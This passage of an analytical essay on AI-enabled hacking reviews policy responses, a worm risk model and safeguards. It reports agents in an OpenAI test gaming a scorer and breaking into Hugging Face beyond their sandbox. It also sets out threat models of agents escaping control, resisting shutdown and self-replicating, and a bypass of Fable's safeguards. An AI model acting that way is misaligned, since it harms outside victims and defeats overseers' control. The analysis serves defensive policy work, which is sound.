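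Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Several of these measures would apply before a model reaches any customer, so they address what AI might do inside a company. But these are one executive's proposals, so they aren't evidence of what officials think. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", the charge LeCun had made a year earlier.

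These responses suggest that concern about hacking led governments to examine autonomous agents, rather than the other way around. Governments had already begun to address AI hacking because of human attackers. When agents then hacked outsiders by themselves, the incidents gave regulators a concrete reason to examine how companies control agents. A break-in has a victim and a date, so it is much easier to investigate than a general worry about misaligned AI.

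### Attacks, tests and rival states

If fear of agents does not explain why governments gave AI hacking more priority, the most obvious alternative is that people were already using AI in attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI hacking tools and ransomware written by AI. According to the report, AI very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. Its contribution to data theft and ransomware appeared limited and secondary to other causes, and some of the recorded increase may only reflect better detection.

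Timing also counts against this explanation, because Biden's order predates almost all of this evidence. Observed attacks therefore cannot explain why hacking was on the list in 2023. They help explain why it stayed there, and the espionage campaign made the danger much easier to describe to a politician.

A different explanation is that AI's hacking ability is relatively easy to measure. Musheno's point that success at hacking is easy to check applies to government tests as well as to training. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023 and has repeatedly made its tests harder as those capabilities improved. Biological weapons are much harder to study, because experiments on how much AI helps people make them are expensive, and researchers may break the law or a treaty by running them or publishing the results. A government that wants to base a rule on a measurement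 will therefore find it easier to start with hacking, as the benchmarking process in Trump's order illustrates.

Hacking skill is easy to test, which helps explain why officials chose it as a trigger but does less to explain why they were alarmed. Chess skill is also easy to test, but nobody regulates models for it. The hacking tests are less informative than they seem, because a precise score may not indicate how an attack on a real company would go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a system that placed in the top 3 percent of a hacking competition for secondary-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

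Rivalry between states is the strongest of these explanations for the United States. In March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump released a national cyber strategy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it as a plan to use American cyber capabilities "for both offensive and defensive missions". The June order directs agencies to assess how advanced models might be used for both kinds of mission, and aims to protect American intellectual property from adversaries.

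A government with these aims would want early access to a model like Mythos, regardless of who else it feared. It could fix its own networks before rivals obtained a similar model, and it could learn how the model might help its own hackers. This helps explain why an administration that disliked AI regulation made an exception for cyber. It explains much less about California, which has no foreign intelligence service, or about the EU code, which lists cyber offence alongside three other risks of equal standing.

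The explanations are compatible, and their importance probably changed over time. The early texts covered hacking because forecasters expected people to misuse AI for it. The espionage campaign was then a real case, and Mythos showed that AI had become capable of hacking sooner than many officials expected. Rivalry with other states made the US government willing to act.

### The view from security practitioners

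Some network defenders think the debate focuses on the wrong problem. The Stack quotes Daniel Card, a security professional, who complains that most organisations cannot get their staff to choose decent passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that attackers still beat them with simple scripts. Researchers who spoke to Ars Technica compared AI to hacking toolkits that have existed for decades, which were useful but did not make attackers much more capable. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers in the espionage campaign were not "inventing something new".

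This criticism applies to people who fear criminals with AI and to people who fear runaway agents. Both tend to assume that a shortage of hacking skill limits attacks, so a more skilful model is more dangerous. If most attackers get in because organisations neglect their security, extra skill matters less than both groups expect, and governments would do more good by getting organisations to install updates than by setting thresholds for models.

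The practitioners have long experience, but they made these remarks in November 2025, five months before Mythos. Mythos found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems, and good passwords do not protect against those. Neglected security also makes automated attacks more dangerous, because an agent can try thousands of badly run networks that no human hacker would bother with. Murray shared many of the doubts about Anthropic's report but still thought defenders would be foolish to assume that AI hacking would stay as weak as critics said it was.

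Card's complaint about patching has become more relevant since then. Each flaw that Project Glasswing's partners find remains exploitable until someone writes a fix and the organisations that use the software install it. Attackers can study a published fix to identify the flaw, so the organisations slowest to update may be in more danger after a flaw is found than before.

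## Does it matter whether a person or the AI agent started the attack?

At first, it matters little to an organisation under attack whether a person or an AI agent started it, because either way the organisation has to shut out the intruder, find out what was taken and repair the flaw. The difference matters much more to anyone trying to prevent the next attack, because a measure that stops one kind of attacker may not stop the other. For example, the threat of prison may deter a criminal but not an agent, which may have to be contained with a better sandbox.

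### From weapon to attacker

In a March 2026 report, Kraprayoon and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describe "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which could be both a new tool for attackers and a new attacker. These agents could run hacking campaigns against well-defended networks for weeks or months without human supervision. To qualify, an agent would have to match at least ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million, roughly the level of a well-known criminal gang. No system met this standard when they wrote the report.

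One estimate is that such agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It is based on the assumptions that an agent would need to complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 192 hours, and that the length of task agents can manage would keep doubling every seven to eight months. The later date came from UK AISI's hacking tests, in which models managed tasks of 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours from there would take about 7.2 doublings. At the 4.7-month doubling time that the institute reported in February 2026, that would take just under three years, so the date would be spring 2028 instead. Task length is only a rough guide because it leaves out abilities such as hiding from people searching for the agent.

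Besides hacking, an autonomous agent would have to run its own computers, coordinate its copies, obtain money and chips, avoid shutdown and improve itself. A human operator could do some of this work, such as renting servers, but each intervention leaves traces that investigators can follow. Attackers who want to stay hidden therefore have a reason to build agents that need no help. These agents would also be the hardest to stop if the operator lost control, which is a good argument for considering AI-enabled hacking and autonomous agent risk together.

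Kraprayoon and colleagues describe three ways an operator could lose control of an agent. The agent's goals could diverge from the operator's, so that an agent sent to disrupt a military network spreads to civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. An enemy could take over the agent's communications and turn it against its operator. Or several agents could interfere with one another in the same networks and cause outages that none of their operators wanted. In a hijacking, a different human attacker controls the agent, so keeping outsiders away from an agent's controls protects against both misuse and loss of control.

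The report also warns of two unlikely but catastrophic outcomes. One is an accidental nuclear crisis, which an agent could cause while following its orders exactly. Armed forces increasingly use the same satellites and networks for conventional and nuclear missions, so an attack on an ordinary military system could also disrupt nuclear command. The country under attack might mistake this for the start of a first strike and have only minutes to respond, since a Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States.

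The other outcome is a lasting loss of control, in which runaway agents support themselves and multiply. Kraprayoon and colleagues think early agents might run out of money or computing power before they did much damage. A more capable agent would still have to keep its goals from drifting and resist its developer's attempts to reprogram it or shut it down. Even then, the authorities might limit the number of agents, as they do with cybercriminals. They could fail if agents found a way to improve themselves with few resources, or if officials took bribes to shelter them.

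*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, by Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University, explains why states might deploy such agents before they can control them. A state gains leverage if it can cut off another country's electricity, fuel and water. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Fear of falling behind would encourage states to skip some testing. If one of these agents escaped control, it would already be designed to attack the services people most depend on.

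A runaway robot tank eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar argue that a software weapon has no such limit, because it can copy itself to other machines. They answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile for this by noting that the NotPetya worm spread around the world in 2017 even though it could not adapt. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because NotPetya took up only a few hundred kilobytes and ran on ordinary office computers. An agent has to bring a model with it or stay connected to one, and many of the agents in Palisade's experiment took control of a machine but failed to install a working model.

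### NotPetya

NotPetya better supports a simpler point, that a program without any AI can go far beyond its makers' purpose. Russia designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine and released it during the conflict between the two countries. It spread using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

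About a quarter of the roughly 670,000 infected machines were outside Ukraine, and the worm also harmed companies in Russia. The shipping company Maersk nearly lost all its data. One backup server in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline shortly before the attack.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate the worldwide damage at about $10 billion and think a substantial part of it may have been accidental. They rely mostly on a study that found $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies outside Ukraine and a $7.3 billion fall in revenue further down their supply chains. A less reliable method, based on a Ukrainian minister's estimate, gives $2.6 billion.

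The people who launched NotPetya chose to start the attack but could not control where it spread. Maersk, whose computers it wiped, would have faced much the same repairs if a runaway AI agent had done the damage.

### A risk model for human attackers

Halstead and Righetti, of the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, studied how much more damage worms like NotPetya would do if AI helped more people to make them. They focus on "elite exploits", which give an attacker a high level of control over widely used software without the victim having to click on anything. They think making such an exploit is much harder than the rest of the work, and that this difficulty stops most would-be attackers today.

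They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they estimate C, the chance that a randomly chosen member could make a worm that destroys data, and W, the chance that at least one member would be willing to release it. The chance of at least one attack in a year is

P = 1 − (1 − C₁W₁)(1 − C₂W₂)(1 − C₃W₃)(1 − C₄W₄)(1 − C₅W₅)

Multiplying P by the damage from an attack gives the expected damage from the first major attack. The table shows Halstead and Righetti's middle estimates for a world without further progress in AI. The last column is the product of the other three figures, which is each class's yearly chance of an attack.

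| Attacker | Can make an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Willing | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Individual professional | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State-level team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these add up to about 4 percent a year. The risk is low because the individuals who would release a worm don't have the skill to make one, and the states that do rarely want to release it. AI could change this by giving those individuals the skill. If AI enabled a quarter of individual professionals to make elite exploits, the yearly chance of an attack by an individual professional would rise from 0.007 percent to 1.7 percent, even if AI didn't help larger teams at all.

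Halstead and Righetti also surveyed security experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). They asked about a world in which AI had given a quarter of individual professionals this skill, and anyone could download the model without safeguards. The median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41 percent, about 3.5 times the figure without this advance. The median superforecaster said 15 percent, a threefold increase. The risk model's own estimate of the extra cost is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

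All these figures are rough. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first round of the survey, and only four experts answered the second. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that any ten-person team would release such a worm at 4 percent, while the median expert put it at 60 percent and the median superforecaster at 90 percent. Respondents also put the total yearly damage without further AI progress at about ten times the estimate based on past attacks, which Halstead and Righetti find implausible. The survey ended in January 2026, before Mythos, and its median forecasts for when AI would provide this much help, 2029 and 2031, now look too late.

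The risk model covers only human attackers. If an agent attacked on its own, the step about making exploits would stay much the same, because a flaw is no harder to exploit when nobody asked for the attack. Instead of human attackers' willingness to attack, the risk model would need estimates of how many agents are running and how often each one attacks without being told to, which depends on the agent's training and task. It would also need a step for whether the agent gets out of its developer's systems. Whether the public can download the AI model would matter less, since an agent inside a company could attack before the model's release.

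Damage would be the hardest part of the model to adapt. The model assumes a worm that encrypts, wipes or corrupts data and cannot rewrite its own code after release. An agent looking for the answers to a test would have no obvious reason to wipe anything, but it could change its methods when defenders blocked it. How far it spread would depend on how many suitable machines each copy found before someone removed that copy.

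### When nobody gave the order

The threat of punishment can deter human attackers, but it is unlikely to make an AI agent reconsider during an attack, because the agent cannot go to prison and has no country to protect. Halstead and Righetti describe a Ukrainian criminal group that infected about ten million computers with the Conficker worm but never used them for a major attack, because the worm had attracted too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes its hackers, but it arrested the group behind the attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline after the attack caused a diplomatic incident. Fear of retaliation also restrains governments. With an agent, the threat of punishment can still make the company that runs it more careful beforehand.

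A human attacker's motive also helps defenders predict the target, so banks expect thieves and defence ministries expect spies. Hugging Face had little reason to expect agents that were trying to fool an automated scorer. But an agent's motive may be easier to remove than a criminal's. Banks can't get rid of the money that attracts thieves, but OpenAI could have taken the impossible tasks out of its test.

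Identifying the attacker is also harder if investigators assume somebody ordered the attack. Kraprayoon and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional scenario set in 2029, in which an agent escapes while American intelligence agencies are testing it. Months later, a skilled attacker starts breaking into cloud companies. Western researchers blame the Chinese military until Chinese researchers report attacks on their own companies. American analysts recognise their agent's methods but cannot tell the public. In a real crisis, a government that made the same mistake might retaliate against the wrong country. The Hugging Face case was easier to resolve because OpenAI had records of what its agents had done and shared its findings. A foreign spy agency would be unlikely to share such findings.

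Criminal law often depends on what a person intended. In Britain, for example, developing malware is illegal if the developer intends to use it to commit a crime. Kraprayoon and colleagues expect intent to become harder to establish as agents act with less direction. Nobody at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face, so a court would more naturally ask whether the company had been careful enough. States have a broader duty under international law to take reasonable steps to prevent activities on their territory from seriously harming other countries. In war, they must also distinguish military targets from civilian ones. If an agent is too likely to escape its operator's control, using it might be unlawful even against a legitimate target.

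An attack with a person behind it may also be easier to call off, because police or diplomats can put pressure on that person. But a person's involvement doesn't guarantee that an attack can be stopped, as NotPetya showed. WannaCry, a worm that North Korea apparently released in 2017 to raise money, stopped after seven hours only because its code contained an accidental kill switch. Building a deliberate kill switch into a military agent is difficult, because the state that owns the agent does not want its enemies to be able to use the switch. Kraprayoon and colleagues recommend automatic shutdown mechanisms that end an operation when in doubt, even if more missions fail.

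### Which safeguards cover which case

Some safeguards stop people from getting an AI system's help, and others limit what an agent can do once it is running. The table compares them. "Restricted access" means releasing a model only to selected users.

| Safeguard | Person misusing AI | Agent acting on its own | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Helps | Little help | Attackers can disguise their requests |
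| Customer checks | Helps | No help | Cannot cover models that anyone can download |
| Restricted access | Helps | No help | The developer's own agents still use the model |
| Isolated test environments | No help | Helps | Flaws and mistakes can leave a way out |
| Limited credentials for agents | Little help | Helps | Agents may find other credentials |
| Monitoring a developer's own agents | Little help | Helps | Somebody has to act on the warning |
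| Patching | Helps | Helps | Users may install fixes too late |
| Protection of weights | Prevents theft | Prevents unauthorised copying | Useless for open-weight models |
| Incident response | Helps | Helps | Starts after something has gone wrong |

Patching helps whether a person or an AI agent started the attack, because a repaired flaw is closed to every attacker. Halstead and Righetti think that 90 percent of users of popular software probably install a fix within two weeks to three months of its release. AI can speed up finding flaws, exploiting them and writing fixes, but it does less to get users to install them. They therefore expect better AI hacking skills to raise the risk for the first few months, and are unsure about the effect after that.

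Protecting the weights works against both thieves and runaway agents. But Kraprayoon and colleagues expect it only to delay the spread of dangerous agents, because other developers will eventually build similar models. The delay gives defenders time to improve their systems.

The worm survey offers some evidence about restricting access to AI models, though only for human attackers. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought a closed model with safeguards would be less dangerous than an open-weight model without them. They also saw some benefit in giving trusted defenders a four-month head start before an open release. Respondents disagreed widely about the size of these effects, and several doubted that four months would be enough. Respondents expected that safeguards such as refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers.

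### No customer to screen out

A company that treats AI hacking only as misuse may spend its money on the wrong safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI had no malicious customer to screen out because its own staff had started the test. Access to the research model behind most of the agents was already about as restricted as it could be.

OpenAI replies that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If OpenAI is right, a safeguard against criminal customers can also catch an agent that nobody told to attack, provided the safeguard examines what the model is doing and not just who is using it. The company also found that agents attacked far less often under its production set-up, which makes the claim more credible.

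The reply does not fully answer the objection, because OpenAI had switched off these safeguards for the test. Other developers do the same to measure what their models can do, so they are likely to test their most capable models with the least protection. Detecting the behaviour might not have been enough either, since staff had let the test continue after an alert in June.

In its plans since the attack, OpenAI largely concedes this point. It is tightening its sandboxes and network limits, monitoring agents' reasoning and centralising its incident response. A monitor that alerts staff without blocking the model would let the company keep measuring a model's full hacking skill while watching for attacks on outsiders. These measures would have done little against the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, in which outsiders used a product that was already on sale. A company that replaced its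 misuse safeguards with controls on its own agents would reduce the risk from those agents but leave its products more open to misuse.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, criticises restricted access for a different reason in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies, and draws money and attention away from patching and other defences. One of its examples is Fable 5, a public version of Mythos that Anthropic released on 9 June with safeguards that passed risky requests to an older model. Three days later, Amazon told the White House about a way around the safeguards. The government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both because it could not easily comply. This showed other countries that the United States could cut off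 their access at any time.

The argument about power is persuasive, since a government that can block a model for safety reasons can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. There is less evidence that restrictions take resources from other defences. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, but does not show that restricting AI models caused the proposal. Project Glasswing strengthened defences while restricting a model. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos".

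The paper supporting open models is right that such restrictions do not last. It cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a similar gap for hacking skill. But supporting open models has a drawback, because neither customer checks nor protection of weights works for them.

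The Stimson Center argued for stronger defences three weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the attack adds support to that argument. One of OpenAI's agents had found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. Cancelling those credentials earlier would have made the attack harder for the agents and protected the accounts from any criminal who found the same dataset.
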